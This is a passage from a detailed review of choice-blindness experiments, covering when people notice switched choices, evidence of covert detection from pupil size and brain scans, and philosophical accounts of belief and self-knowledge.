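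Marchant and colleagues tested whether people report more switches when they have reason to doubt the researchers. In the first of three experiments, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and then clicked either a reason for their choice, such as "Eyes", or "I chose the other card". After the eighth of 15 choices, a fake Windows error appeared for two of the three groups. An actor posing as a researcher came to fix it, and either acted confident or admitted that he lacked the skills. On the next switched trial, 44% of the students who met the incompetent researcher reported the switch, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of a control group that saw no error. Before the error, the three groups had reported switches at nearly the same rate.

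In the second experiment, the actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and praised or disparaged the laboratory. Five of the 20 students who heard it disparaged caught the first switch, while none of the 21 who heard it praised did. The third experiment, with 442 people online, varied only a welcome message that presented the research team as more or less experienced. Again, people who expected less competence were more likely to catch the first switch. In all three experiments, the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant by the last switch.

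The researchers explain the results with signal detection theory. They propose that a switch produces a faint, unreliable sense of error, which people report only if it passes a threshold, and that trust in the experimenter raises this threshold. The second experiment fits this explanation well. Students who had heard bad things about the laboratory reported more real switches (20% against 8%), but they also reported more switches that had not happened (2.9% against 0.4%). A lower threshold would have about this effect even if the students were no better at telling switched faces from unswitched ones.

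In the first experiment, by contrast, students with the incompetent researcher reported nearly three times as many real switches after the fake error as those with the competent one, and made hardly any more false reports. Perhaps distrust led them to check the faces more carefully, but they still missed more than half of the switches.

### Is it only politeness?

Studies have not found that people who are more eager for approval report fewer switches, a pattern we would expect if people kept quiet to please the experimenter. Sauerland and colleagues gave their adolescents a questionnaire about the need for approval and found no significant relation to detection. According to Marchant and colleagues, measures of social desirability and compliance have consistently failed to explain who detects switches. Strandberg and colleagues found no clear effect of a preference for being consistent,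 a trait that other research had linked to giving in to social pressure.

These results are evidence against the idea that choice blindness mainly affects unusually compliant people. They are weaker evidence against ordinary courtesy as an explanation, because if the situation makes nearly everyone reluctant to accuse a researcher of a mistake, differences in personality will predict little.

*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (Remington and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 autistic adults with 32 non-autistic adults. Earlier research suggests that autistic people conform less to other people's opinions, so they should report more switches if social pressure keeps participants quiet. Participants chose one face from each of 25 pairs on a laptop and ticked reasons from a list that included "I did not intend to choose this face". The program switched five of the choices, and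 the two groups detected the switches about equally often.

Remington and colleagues' conclusion that social demands do not influence choice blindness is too strong. Both groups detected so few switches that a difference would have been hard to see, and the researchers did not measure how susceptible their participants were to social pressure. Ticking a box on a laptop is also much less awkward than contradicting someone face to face, so there may have been little pressure for the autistic participants to resist. But both groups missed many switches even in this less awkward setting, which is evidence that people don't keep quiet only to spare an experimenter's feelings.

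In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) found that people still miss false feedback when they know they are supposed to detect it. Politeness alone is unlikely to explain this, because an instruction to look for errors should remove most of the awkwardness of pointing them out. In the eyewitness study by Sagana and colleagues, an explicit warning that errors might occur did not significantly raise the detection rate.

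The social setting affects how many switches people report, but it probably doesn't account for all the misses. Researchers can't tell from the number of reports alone how many people notice a switch and say nothing, so they have also measured pupil size.

### Going back to the moment of choice

A different way of questioning participants produced one of the largest changes in detection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with 30 students in France, using the Lund group's photographs (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013). For two of the three switched choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons as usual. For the third, she handed it over face down and began a long interview.

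The interviewer asked the student to imagine being back at the moment of choosing, hearing the question and seeing the two faces. She asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how the student knew that the choice was made. She never asked why, because that tends to elicit justifications, and she avoided suggesting anything about the faces. The student turned over the photograph only after 17 to 45 minutes.

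| | Ordinary question | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Caught at once | 10% | 32% |
| Caught by any measure | 33% | 80% |

Most of the detections after an interview came only in later questioning, around the time when the experimenter revealed the trick. The interview may have made these detections easier simply because a student can more readily pick out a choice he discussed for half an hour than one he discussed for less than a minute. The immediate detections avoid this problem, but there were only eight after interviews and five after ordinary questions.

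The interviewer also knew the photograph was the wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues considered keeping the interviewer unaware but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original procedure. They checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but this doesn't rule out subtler encouragement. They also acknowledge that the interview changes the social situation by giving students more confidence in their own experience.

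The interview came after the choice, so it could not have made students study the faces more carefully beforehand, and it greatly lengthened the time they had to remember them. Many students must still have remembered enough to recognize the wrong face half an hour later. So when students miss a switch after two seconds, they probably remember the original but don't compare it with the photograph in front of them.

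Petitmengin and colleagues go further and conclude that the interview gives people reliable access to how they made their decisions. Noticing the switch does not establish this, because a student can recognize that a photograph shows the wrong woman without knowing why he chose the other one. In their own analysis, all the students who missed the switch after an interview had chosen by the feeling a face gave them, while most of those who noticed it had chosen at least partly by comparing features. So someone who chose by feeling might describe that feeling accurately and still not recognize the face.

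The interview therefore clearly improved the students' use of memory, and may or may not have improved their introspection. A better test would compare their descriptions with an independent record of the choice. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest recording eye movements, which would at least show whether a student who remembers looking at the left-hand face first really did.

### Comparing across topics

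The experiments differ in much more than their topic, so their results are a poor basis for ranking topics by how well people know what they think about them.

| What people chose or reported | How they could object | Caught at once | Caught by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School chairs, ages 11–16 | In writing, when giving reasons | 10% | 56% |
| Toys, ages 7–10 | By telling the experimenter | 54% | About 60% |
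| Pension funds | By telling the experimenter | Not given separately | 25% if similar, 34% if dissimilar |
| Political statements | By changing the answer on a tablet | 58% | Not given separately |
| Rule-breaking, same day | By telling the interviewer | 85% | 90% |
| Rule-breaking, a week later | By telling the interviewer | 64% | Over 90% |

Experiments with the same kind of material can give very different results. In *This is the person you selected* (2014), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach showed people films of staged crimes and had them make choices about faces. When the choice was a matter of evaluation, participants missed only 27% of the switches at the time, compared with 87% for the Lund participants, so the use of faces evidently doesn't by itself explain why people miss switches.

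Comparisons that keep the material the same are more informative. They suggest that people catch more switches when they have reason to distrust the record, or when they are asked to recall their choice before seeing what they supposedly chose. People also catch more switches when their opinions are extreme, though researchers can't assign opinions at random. Telling people that a choice has consequences, or letting them keep what they chose, has made no reliable difference.

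The chocolate study is harder to interpret. The researchers tested children with both chocolates and faces, but chocolates are more familiar than the faces, better liked and easier to name. Testing children with unfamiliar chocolates in plain wrappers would help show which of these differences matters.

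## Pupil size, brain imaging and later recall: do people notice without saying so?

Most of the detection rates so far depend on what people said, so they can't show how many people noticed a switch and kept quiet. Moore and Haggard proposed two tests of this in their 2006 paper, *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know'*. Researchers could use more important choices, as the moral and political surveys later did, or give participants independent evidence that they would sometimes not get what they intended.

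Johansson and colleagues replied that they had by then tested close to 500 people, many of whom were "utterly surprised" to learn of the trick. They also found it very odd that people who had just predicted they would notice such a switch might have noticed one and kept quiet. In the interview, people could still say they had noticed after the experimenter revealed the trick, when they had little reason left to be polite.

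This is a good reply to the suggestion that people saw through the trick and played along. It is weaker against the possibility that some people saw the wrong face and concluded that they had pointed to it by mistake. They would be astonished to hear about the hidden cards, and they could honestly predict that they would notice an experimenter switching photographs, because they wouldn't think that had happened to them. Only the last part of the interview was likely to identify them, and only if they still remembered the face and thought it worth mentioning.

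### Wider pupils after a switch

Pupils widen when people are surprised, aroused or thinking hard. People can't control this, so pupil size may show a reaction they don't mention.

In *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, Pärnamets (2015) summarizes an early version of the Lund group's main pupil study. Seventy-six people chose between 36 pairs of faces on a screen while an eye tracker recorded their eyes. After each choice, they clicked the facial feature that had mattered most, or an option saying they preferred the other face. The program switched eight of the choices, and people caught 59% of the switches. When they caught a switch, their pupils were wider, they answered faster, and they looked less at the face and more at the list of options than when they missed one.

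Pärnamets argues that these differences help rule out demand characteristics as an explanation of choice blindness. But people who object would have to look at the list to find that option, whether or not others had noticed the switch and kept quiet. Deciding to object may also be exciting enough to widen the pupils. A better test is to compare unreported switches with ordinary trials, in which nothing is switched.

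Descriptions of the later version, *Looking at choice blindness* (2023) by Pärnamets and four colleagues, differ somewhat on this. Grassi and colleagues write that pupils were wider after unreported switches than on ordinary trials, though not as wide as after reported ones. Vogel, whose three thesis advisers worked on the study, writes that unreported switches and ordinary trials differed very little. Both descriptions could be right if the difference was small but reliable.

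Pärnamets and colleagues thought the wider pupils might reflect mental effort, and concluded that people were unaware of the switches they accepted. People also took longer to answer after accepting a switch than on ordinary trials. Grassi and colleagues think people probably noticed some of the unreported switches and missed others. A strong reaction on some trials and none on the rest would give the same average as a weak reaction on all of them, so the average can't show which explanation is right.

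### Asking people which choices the program switched

Grassi and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, ran two experiments to find out how much people notice without reporting it. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs for three seconds each and chose the one in each pair they thought had been rated higher in a photography competition. For 16 of the pairs, they then looked at a cross for two and a half seconds, looked at a photograph for five seconds, and explained why they had chosen it. For eight of those pairs, it was the photograph they had rejected. The second experiment had the same structure, but 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces, in black and white as in the Lund studies.

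At the end, the experimenter asked whether participants had noticed anything special, and then told them about the switches. Participants also got a sheet showing all 30 pairs and marked the ones they thought the program had switched.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Marked on the sheet | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Reported at once or marked | 92.1% | 71.7% |
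| Unreported switches that people marked | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Unswitched pairs that people marked by mistake | 3.3% | 8.7% |

The fifth row leaves out 11 switches after which people gave ambiguous answers.

The rate of immediate reports is high partly because there were eight switches, and people became more likely to speak up as they encountered more of them. Only 10 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment reported the first switch, but 31 marked it on the sheet. The raters also counted an explanation as a report if it clearly described the photograph the person had originally chosen, even if the person didn't complain. In the Lund studies, someone who praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman was counted as not having detected the switch.

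At least some of the participants who said nothing had noticed a switch, and some of the evidence for this covert detection doesn't depend on the sheet. At the second switch, one participant remarked, "It has happened twice now that I selected a different picture," and so had apparently noticed the first one without saying so. In the photograph experiment, 30 of the 34 people with a recorded answer mentioned the wrong pictures before the experimenter had revealed anything. Even people who had never objected during the task described those pictures accurately.

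### Why people said nothing

In the photograph experiment, eight people reported every switch, 23 reported some and 10 reported none. Thirteen of the 23 also gave reasons for not reporting the others, and could choose more than one reason. Eleven said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven said they thought something had gone wrong with the computer or the experiment. Among the 10 who reported nothing, nine said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of them was visibly surprised by the first two switches, and then gave reasons for choices he or she had not made.

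People picked these reasons from a list after they had learned about the trick, so the reasons may be tidier than what they thought at the time. Still, they differ from the explanation Moore and Haggard had in mind, that people are unwilling to admit a suspicion. Someone who thinks he pressed the wrong key blames himself, and someone who thinks the wrong pictures are part of the task sees nothing to report. This may be why questionnaires about compliance and the need for approval have been so poor at predicting who reports a switch.

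Some people may not have cared which picture they got. One said of a switched pair, "It was a 50:50 decision," and later marked that pair correctly. People reported more switches when they had been confident in their choice, but confidence was less closely related to what they marked on the sheet, and with faces there was no clear relation. Grassi and colleagues infer that people noticed switches even when they had been unsure, but didn't bother to mention them. That is plausible for the photographs, but people remembered so little about the faces when filling in the sheet that a real relation could easily have been missed.

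The face experiment also gives a reason to distrust open questions about whether anything seemed odd. Twenty-two of the 23 people had reported at least one switch aloud, but when the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special, only 11 of the 20 who answered mentioned the switches. So at least eight people had reported a switch during the task but did not mention it again, perhaps because they thought it was part of the experiment or that they had already said enough. In 2005, a similar question had produced only one detection, which is weak evidence that nobody else had noticed anything.

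### What the sheet can show

Marking a pair correctly doesn't prove that someone noticed the switch when it happened. Suppose a woman chose a photograph of a lake, received one of a forest, and explained it without noticing the switch. Half an hour later, she learns that the program switched some pictures and sees both photographs side by side. If she remembers choosing the lake and talking about the forest, she can work out that they were switched. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have made such inferences. The French interview study suggests this is a realistic concern, since many students there seem to have remembered their original choice without comparing it with the photograph in their hand.

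Guessing is a smaller problem for the photographs. People mistakenly marked only 30 unswitched pairs, far too few for lucky guesses to explain how they found 83% of the switches they had not reported.

For faces, guessing matters much more. If people marked unreported switches by luck as often as they marked unswitched pairs, the share they really recognized falls from 29% to about 23%. It could be even lower, because the program had asked people to explain only 16 of their choices, and someone guessing would have reason to pick only from those. If all 44 mistaken marks fell on the eight unswitched pairs that each person had explained, people marked about 24% of those pairs by mistake, and they would have recognized hardly any of the unreported switches.

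Forgetting, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. In the face experiment, people marked only 53% of the switches they had reported aloud, so they forgot nearly half of the switches they had certainly noticed. If they forgot silently noticed switches equally often, and guessed at the average rate of 8.7%, they had noticed about 47% of the switches they didn't report. The result for faces is therefore compatible with anything from very little covert detection to quite a lot.

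Grassi and colleagues also say that up to 80% of participants in the photograph experiment showed covert detection. This figure counts the 33 of 41 participants who failed to report at least one of the eight switches. It is a very generous upper limit, because it would include someone who reported seven switches and did not notice the eighth at all.

### Pupils that widened without any other sign

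Pupil size can be used to check the sheet, because the eye tracker recorded it while the photograph was on the screen, before anyone spoke or knew about the trick. The researchers matched the brightness of the pictures, since pupils also respond to light. They then compared pupil size from two to four seconds after the photograph appeared with pupil size on ordinary trials. The table gives the estimated difference, in standard deviations of pupil size during the second before the photograph appeared.

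| Switches that people | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at once | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Only marked on the sheet | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Neither reported nor marked | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The middle row is the best evidence for covert detection. People who said nothing but later marked the pair had reacted about as strongly as people who complained. This makes it less likely that they worked out the switch only afterwards.

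The last row is a problem for this interpretation. Grassi and colleagues had expected pupils to look the same after these switches as on ordinary trials, because people had presumably missed them. The result for photographs is too uncertain to test this, since it comes from 16 trials by 11 people. The prediction failed for faces, where pupils widened about as much after switches that people neither reported nor marked as after those they reported at once.

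Perhaps people noticed these switches too and then forgot them, as they forgot many of the switches they had reported. But the result would be the same if a switch can widen people's pupils without their ever becoming aware of it. The paper calls its evidence for covert detection "conclusive", which seems too strong when pupils widened even after switches that nobody gave any other sign of noticing.

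Pupils might also react to the rejected picture for reasons unrelated to the mismatch. People usually like that picture less, and they may have looked at it less before choosing. The researchers could test this by openly showing people some of the pictures they had rejected, without describing them as their choices. If their pupils widened just as much, the reaction would be weak evidence of covert detection.

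Pupil size is unreliable on any single trial, even as a sign that a switch has occurred. Grassi and colleagues used it to classify trials as switched or unswitched, and were right 345 times out of 527 for photographs and 175 times out of 288 for faces. When they used it to tell reported switches from unreported ones, they did no better than chance. People may have noticed both kinds equally, or the measure may be too noisy to detect a real difference.

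### Brain activity after unreported switches

Vogel scanned 57 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures the changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. The participants chose between faces, and a program switched some of their choices. When people reported a switch, activity increased in several areas that help monitor rewards and errors, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and in others involved in memory and reasoning. When people did not report a switch, Vogel found no increases, only decreases in areas towards the back of the brain.

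This is evidence against widespread covert detection, because people who had noticed the wrong face should have shown at least some of the same reaction as those who objected. Grassi and colleagues cite the study to support their own view, saying that switches produced activity in areas that process errors and surprise. But the activity Vogel reports was for switches people detected. Still, brain scans can miss weak effects, and some of the activity after a reported switch may come from deciding to object rather than from noticing the switch.

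In a second analysis of the same scans, Vogel compared unreported switches with ordinary trials during the period when people saw the face and silently explained their choice. This time, activity was higher after unreported switches. The areas included some that people use to think about other people's minds, and parts of the right prefrontal cortex that help check memories and control thought.

Vogel concludes that people explain themselves much as they explain others, and that doing so takes extra effort after a switch because a true memory conflicts with a false belief about what they chose. Someone who knows the face is wrong and is making up a reason would also need to check his memory, and might well think about what the experimenter expects to hear. The second analysis therefore fits covert detection about as well as it fits sincere confabulation.

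### Making it easier to object

If people notice switches but keep quiet, they should report many more when they have no reason to stay silent. James Moore, one of the two critics from 2006, had proposed giving people evidence that what they intend doesn't always happen. He later joined the Lund group in an experiment that came close to this. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people chose between faces by dragging a cursor to the one they preferred. They could reject the face that appeared by pressing a button marked "I actually prefer the other face".

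On some trials, the cursor moved normally but the wrong face appeared, and people accepted it 77% of the time. On others, the program forced the cursor over to the wrong face, and people accepted it only 27% of the time. People were evidently willing to press the button when they had seen something go wrong, so general reluctance to object can't explain most of the 77%. But some people may have noticed the wrong face after a normal movement and blamed themselves, whereas those who saw the cursor swerve could blame the cursor.

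The experiment also had trials in which the cursor swerved to the wrong side but the face that appeared was the one the person had wanted. People rejected this face 59% of the time, with very high confidence. Some may have used the button to complain about the cursor, since they had no other way to do so. But when they later chose between the same faces, they were less likely to pick the one they had originally preferred. Many people seem to have relied on where the cursor had gone because they weren't sure which face they had chosen. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in these experiments usually know what they chose but don't say so.

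Another way to remove the reasons for silence is to tell people about the switches beforehand, as Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) did in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*. Vogel describes an online experiment with 200 people in which those who knew nothing about the switches missed 58% of them, while those whose task was to catch them missed 24%.

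These figures give a rough upper limit on how many switches people notice without saying so. If the instruction only removed people's reasons for keeping quiet, the whole 34-point difference would be switches that the uninformed group noticed but did not report, or about 59% of all the switches they did not report. The true share is probably lower, because people who know about the switches will try harder to remember their choices and may catch a few by guessing. The limit applies only to this task, since people might have more reason to keep quiet with an experimenter in the room.

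The 24% are the clearest misses in any of these studies, since the researchers had asked these people to object. Missing a switch also made them more likely to pick the face they had wrongly accepted as their choice when they saw the same pairs again.

### Applying the estimates to the 2005 study

Grassi and colleagues estimate from their two experiments combined that 65.5% of the unreported switches were covert detections. In the 2005 face study, people did not report 87% of the switches at the time. If 65.5% of those were covert detections, people missed only 30% of all the switches, and choice blindness would be much less common than it seemed. If the share was 29%, as the sheet suggests for faces, they missed 61%.

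The 65.5% figure is an average across two experiments, 83% for photographs and 29% for faces, and it is closer to the first because photographs made up two-thirds of the unreported switches. The 2005 study used faces, so 29% is the more relevant figure, but it is also the one that guessing and forgetting make most uncertain.

The unreported switches also differed between the two studies. In Tübingen, people reported more than half of the switches immediately, so the rest were ones they found hard to notice or didn't want to mention. The 87% from 2005 probably includes many switches that people would have reported if they had seen eight switches and had more time to look at each photograph. Some of those people may have noticed and kept quiet, which would raise the share of covert detections above 29%.

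Covert detection could be more or less common with the card trick than on a computer. A participant holding a photograph can't think he pressed the wrong key, or easily blame a computer fault, which removes two common reasons for staying silent. But he has just seen the experimenter slide what appeared to be his chosen card across the table, and he may trust that more than his memory of a face he saw for a few seconds. He may also not want to accuse the experimenter in person. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand, though they see no good reason why covert detection should occur only on computers.

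The 2005 study's own estimate is that people missed 74% of the switches. They said only in the interview that they had noticed another 13% of all the switches, or about 15% of those they had not reported at once. The 13% may leave out some people who had noticed, because only those who said so in the interview went on to sort the photographs, whereas everyone in Tübingen got the sheet. The estimates of 30%, 61% and 74% differ so much that the true rate for the card trick remains unknown, but even at the lowest, people failed to notice a substantial number of switches.

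### Reasons from people who had noticed

Covert detection matters less for the finding that people readily explain choices they did not make. In the photograph experiment, 10 people never objected, and all of them later said they had noticed the wrong pictures. Eight of the 10 said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures in front of them. Grassi and colleagues call this confabulation, but if these people knew at the time that they had chosen the other picture, they were only doing what they thought the task required.

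Other cases are less clear. A man who thinks he pressed the wrong key may look at the forest, find he likes it just as well as the lake, and sincerely explain what is good about it. His reasons accurately describe his present opinion, even though they had nothing to do with his choice.

Covert detection would also change the meaning of the raters' scores from 2005, which were the same for switched and real choices. If many speakers had noticed the switch, the raters were failing to distinguish people who knowingly made up a reason from people explaining a real choice. Listeners would still have little basis for telling the two apart, but the speakers would not have been mistaken about what they chose.

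## What the results imply about belief and self-knowledge

Suppose a woman marks on a survey that the state should forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail. A few minutes later, her altered form shows that she wants it permitted, and she accepts this and argues for it. Some people notice a switch and keep quiet, but suppose she hasn't noticed and is sincere. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what she believed when she filled in the form and what she believes while she is arguing.

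### Did she have an attitude at all?

A participant who gives her opinion about surveillance and then endorses the opposite minutes later, without hearing a reason to, may never have had an opinion about it. On this view, people who really hold an attitude don't do this, so her first rating did not express one. Hall and colleagues consider using choice blindness as an "acid test" that an opinion must pass before it counts as real.

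The researchers are reluctant to adopt the test, partly because of what it would imply about Swedes' views on moral issues. It would also discredit much of survey research, including some of their own, because other surveys ask about subjects that presumably matter less to people, such as nasal decongestants or recycling nappies. These implications don't show that the test is wrong. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers express no settled opinion.

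The week-long follow-up by Strandberg and colleagues provides better evidence against the test. People accepted about half of the altered answers. The program picked at random which answers to alter, so people would also have failed to defend about half of the unaltered ones if it had altered them. After a week, 12% of the unaltered answers in the first experiment and 17% in the second had crossed the midpoint of the scale. Even if all of these came from the half that people would have failed to defend, only about 23% and 34% of that half crossed, compared with about 50% if people had been answering at random. So most of the answers that failed the acid test would have stayed on the same side for a week if the program had not altered them.

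This suggests that the acid test does not measure whether a person has a lasting tendency to answer one way. It does not prove that each answer expressed an opinion about that particular policy, because someone who agrees with almost any proposal, or who works out each answer afresh from a general sympathy with the left, would also give similar answers a week later.

Hall and colleagues also consider whether the scale was at fault, so that participants had real attitudes but their ratings failed to capture them. They reply that participants argued for the reversed ratings so convincingly that someone would first have to persuade the participants themselves that the ratings didn't reflect their attitudes. This reply is weak because the participants had just read the ratings they were defending. The unaltered answers are better evidence, because raters who saw only people's explanations could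 reconstruct those ratings fairly well, which would have been impossible if the ratings had meant nothing.

A more modest use of the method would be to measure how large a change has to be before people notice it. Hall and colleagues expect that people would overlook some changes to things they call important and reject some changes to things they call unimportant.

### A change of mind

The philosopher Dominic Lopes proposes that participants' attitudes are real but fickle, a view that Davies (2015) describes and criticizes in *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*. On this view, the woman in the survey misses the switch, so she believes that she favoured permitting surveillance, and this belief leads her to favour it. The reasons she gives therefore support an opinion she now holds, and she is wrong only in thinking that she held it all along.

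If people come to hold the attitudes they defend, choice blindness is evidence that attitudes are unstable, but not that people are ignorant of their own attitudes. Philosophers who defend this reading add that we should believe sincere reports unless we have a good reason not to. A conflicting earlier answer is a poor reason, since people often change their minds. They also point out that later choices and ratings tend to follow the switched answer, which suggests that people do hold the new attitude.

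Johansson, Hall and Gärdenfors describe a similar process in a commentary on William von Hippel and Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. If I trick myself into believing that I have a certain preference so that I can convince you of it, I may end up really having it. Then I am no longer deceiving anyone about what I prefer.

Even on the change-of-mind reading, people are still partly ignorant of themselves. The woman changes her mind because she falsely believes she gave a different answer. And a man who chooses a blond woman and then says "I chose her because she had dark hair" has made a false statement about his own choice, whichever woman he now prefers. Whether these errors count as failures of self-knowledge depends on whether self-knowledge covers only present attitudes or also recent ones and the reasons for them.

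The follow-up ratings also suggest that many people did not change their minds, or changed them only while the conversation lasted. When Strandberg and colleagues asked again a few minutes later, 73% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second had moved to the altered side. The rest, about three in ten, were on the original side, although the same people had just read out the altered answer as their own. After a week, more than half of the accepted answers were on the original side.

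Lopes thinks people's attitudes change because trying to state their reasons distorts what they thought before. Davies objects that the studies behind this claim do not establish it, and that some forms of reasoning could not work if they systematically distorted the attitudes they were about. The Swedish results support Davies. People who explained an unaltered answer kept to it as well as people who only read theirs aloud, and people who accepted an altered answer without explaining it still moved about 20 points. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from the false record, even if giving reasons adds something.

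Davies also doubts that the account fits moral opinions as well as it fits taste. People can prefer cheesecake one moment and strawberry tart the next, but they don't usually decide that lying is fine because they want a change. Hall and colleagues are more sympathetic to flexibility, even on moral questions. One of their statements was about Israel's conflict with Hamas, and they suggest that an extreme, unshakeable opinion on something so complicated may not be an ideal to aim for. That is reasonable, but openness to change usually means responding to arguments or evidence, and the woman with the altered form had received neither.

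Davies notes that a sizeable minority notice the switch, and that some of those who don't still describe their original choice. Neither fickle attitudes nor universal confabulation explains these responses. He suggests that these people remember the relevant features of what they chose, and that others confabulate to fill a gap in memory, as some theories say patients with memory disorders do. However, students in the Lund memory experiment recognized the faces just as well when they had missed the switch. They were often wrong about which face they had chosen, so any gap must be fairly specific.

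### Trusting the record

A third possibility is that the woman still opposes surveillance but trusts the form. Answers on paper rarely change by themselves, while people often misremember what they wrote or tick the wrong box. If the form doesn't match her memory, she has good reason to think her memory is wrong.

People can have good reason to trust a record of their answer over their memory of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person misremembers whether she agreed or disagreed 5% of the time, that the record is wrong 0.1% of the time, and that the errors are independent. If her memory and the record disagree, exactly one is wrong. The chance that only her memory is wrong is 0.05 × 0.999, or about 0.050, and the chance that only the record is wrong is 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.00095. The first is about 53 times as large as the second, so when the two disagree, the record is right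 about 98% of the time.

The odds change quickly with the assumptions:

| How often memory is wrong | How often the record is wrong | If they disagree, the odds favour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | The record, by 53 to 1 |
| 5% | 3% | The record, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 5% | 10% | Memory, by 2 to 1 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | Memory, by 2 to 1 |

Several results fit the idea that people are more likely to reject a false record when they have reason to doubt it. Students reported more switches after meeting an incompetent researcher, who gave them reason to think the record might be wrong. People rejected most false records of having broken rules, which they could check against what they knew of their past. They also corrected extreme opinions more often than mild ones, perhaps because they were surer of what they had answered.

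The calculation assumes that the person compares the record with her memory, but she may never do so, which could also be reasonable. With the figures in the first row, someone who checked 1,000 records would find about 51 disagreements, and her memory would be wrong in 50 of them, so most people would stop checking. Strandberg and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a three-question reasoning test corrected more of the altered answers. People do well on the test by checking answers that come easily to mind, so the result may mean that high scorers were also more likely to check the form. The researchers leave the explanation open, since scores could also be related to better memory or more elaborate opinions.

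People also seem to combine what they remember with what they are told. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a study by Rebouillat and colleagues (2021), who used a brain-computer interface to investigate choice blindness. They found that both internal evidence about the decision and outside feedback influenced what participants reported, though this does not show that people weigh the two correctly.

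Trust in the record explains less about the woman's arguments. The form is good evidence of what she marked, but she could better find out what she thinks about surveillance by considering the issue itself. Participants who corrected their answers apparently did this. They accepted that the form showed what they had marked, blamed themselves for misreading the question, and changed the answer. The woman argued fluently for the opposite of her original answer, as though the view was hers.

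The experimenter's question may be partly responsible, because asking the participant why she agreed invites arguments for agreeing. Once she accepts the recorded answer as her own, she may search her memory only for reasons to support it. She would then find relevant reasons and give them fluently whether or not she had held the view before. But this would also mean that she can give reasons for an opinion without checking whether she holds it, and her trust in the record does not explain why she fails to check.

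### Learning one's attitudes by interpretation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a more general explanation, that people never have direct access to their own attitudes. In his view, they work out what they think much as they work out what others think, using what they themselves say and do, along with their feelings, mental images and inner speech. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar claim about how people know the causes of their behaviour, and self-perception theory is a similar account of how they know their attitudes. Strandberg and colleagues also mention the possibility, which they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the process behind all introspective reports is fundamentally confabulatory.

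Choice blindness supports the view that people ordinarily identify their own attitudes from outside evidence only if three premises hold. The first is that after a switch, people identify their attitude from outside evidence, such as the form. The second is that the result seems no different from an ordinary report, both to them and to listeners. The third is that reports that seem the same probably come from the same kind of process. The third is the weakest, because similar answers can have different origins, as the word counts in the face studies illustrated.

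The corrected answers are a more direct test. In the Lund group's later tablet study, people who rejected an altered answer placed their new mark, on average, within 10 points of the original. The answer on the form in front of them was on the wrong side of the scale, so they must have had other evidence. Carruthers can accept this, because unease at the altered answer, or a silent "no, that's wrong", would also be evidence. But no observer has access to such feelings and thoughts. If people rely on them, they are introspecting, because they learn about their attitudes in a way that others can't, even if the last step is an interpretation.

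This private evidence must often be weak, or people often ignore it. Hall and colleagues note that if people had strong gut feelings about moral questions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. They see this as a problem for theories in which moral judgments come from intuition and arguments follow later. It is also a problem for the view that people can simply feel what they believe.

Nick Chater, a psychologist who worked on the Lund study of preference change, goes further than Carruthers. He argues that the mind has no store of opinions and motives for interpretation to discover. People improvise an answer when a question comes up, and keep their answers roughly consistent by remembering earlier ones. On his view, if the woman had had a settled opinion, she would have consulted it and rejected the form. Instead she improvised, as she always does, using the form as a precedent.

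Chater's view that people improvise their answers from precedents, including their own earlier answers, explains why they readily give reasons for something they did not choose, and why they later tend to follow the false answer. It also explains why unaltered answers stay stable, since people can remember and repeat them. But when an answer had been altered, people moved only about halfway to the altered version, so they did not simply follow the latest precedent. Chater could reply that the original answer was also a precedent, and that people averaged the two.

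Chater may be right that people assemble many answers on the spot, but those answers still depend on lasting characteristics of the person. The Argentine researchers could choose statements in advance that separated the president's supporters from her opponents, so something about these people already shaped their answers. Strandberg and colleagues also cite a long-term American study in which party affiliation stayed unchanged over almost four decades.

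### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Whether those lasting materials amount to a belief depends on what a belief is. Dennett thinks of beliefs as patterns in behaviour. Roughly, a person has a belief if we can predict what she will do well by treating her as a rational agent who has it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that typically go with believing it, such as a readiness to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it and be surprised if it turns out to be false. A person may have some of these dispositions and lack others, and then there is no simple yes or no answer to whether she believes it.

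The woman may be such a case. She was disposed to mark "forbidden" on a blank form, and to defend "permitted" when the form was altered to show that answer. She may vote as before, like the Argentine participants, and feel a little less sure of the altered answer than of her real ones. We need not treat any one of these facts as revealing her true opinion.

The follow-up experiments can serve as a rough version of Dennett's test if we imagine someone using only people's original answers to predict which side of the scale they would be on a week later.

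| Kind of answer | Correct predictions, first experiment | Correct predictions, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88% | 83% |
| Accepted after an alteration | 59% | 53% |

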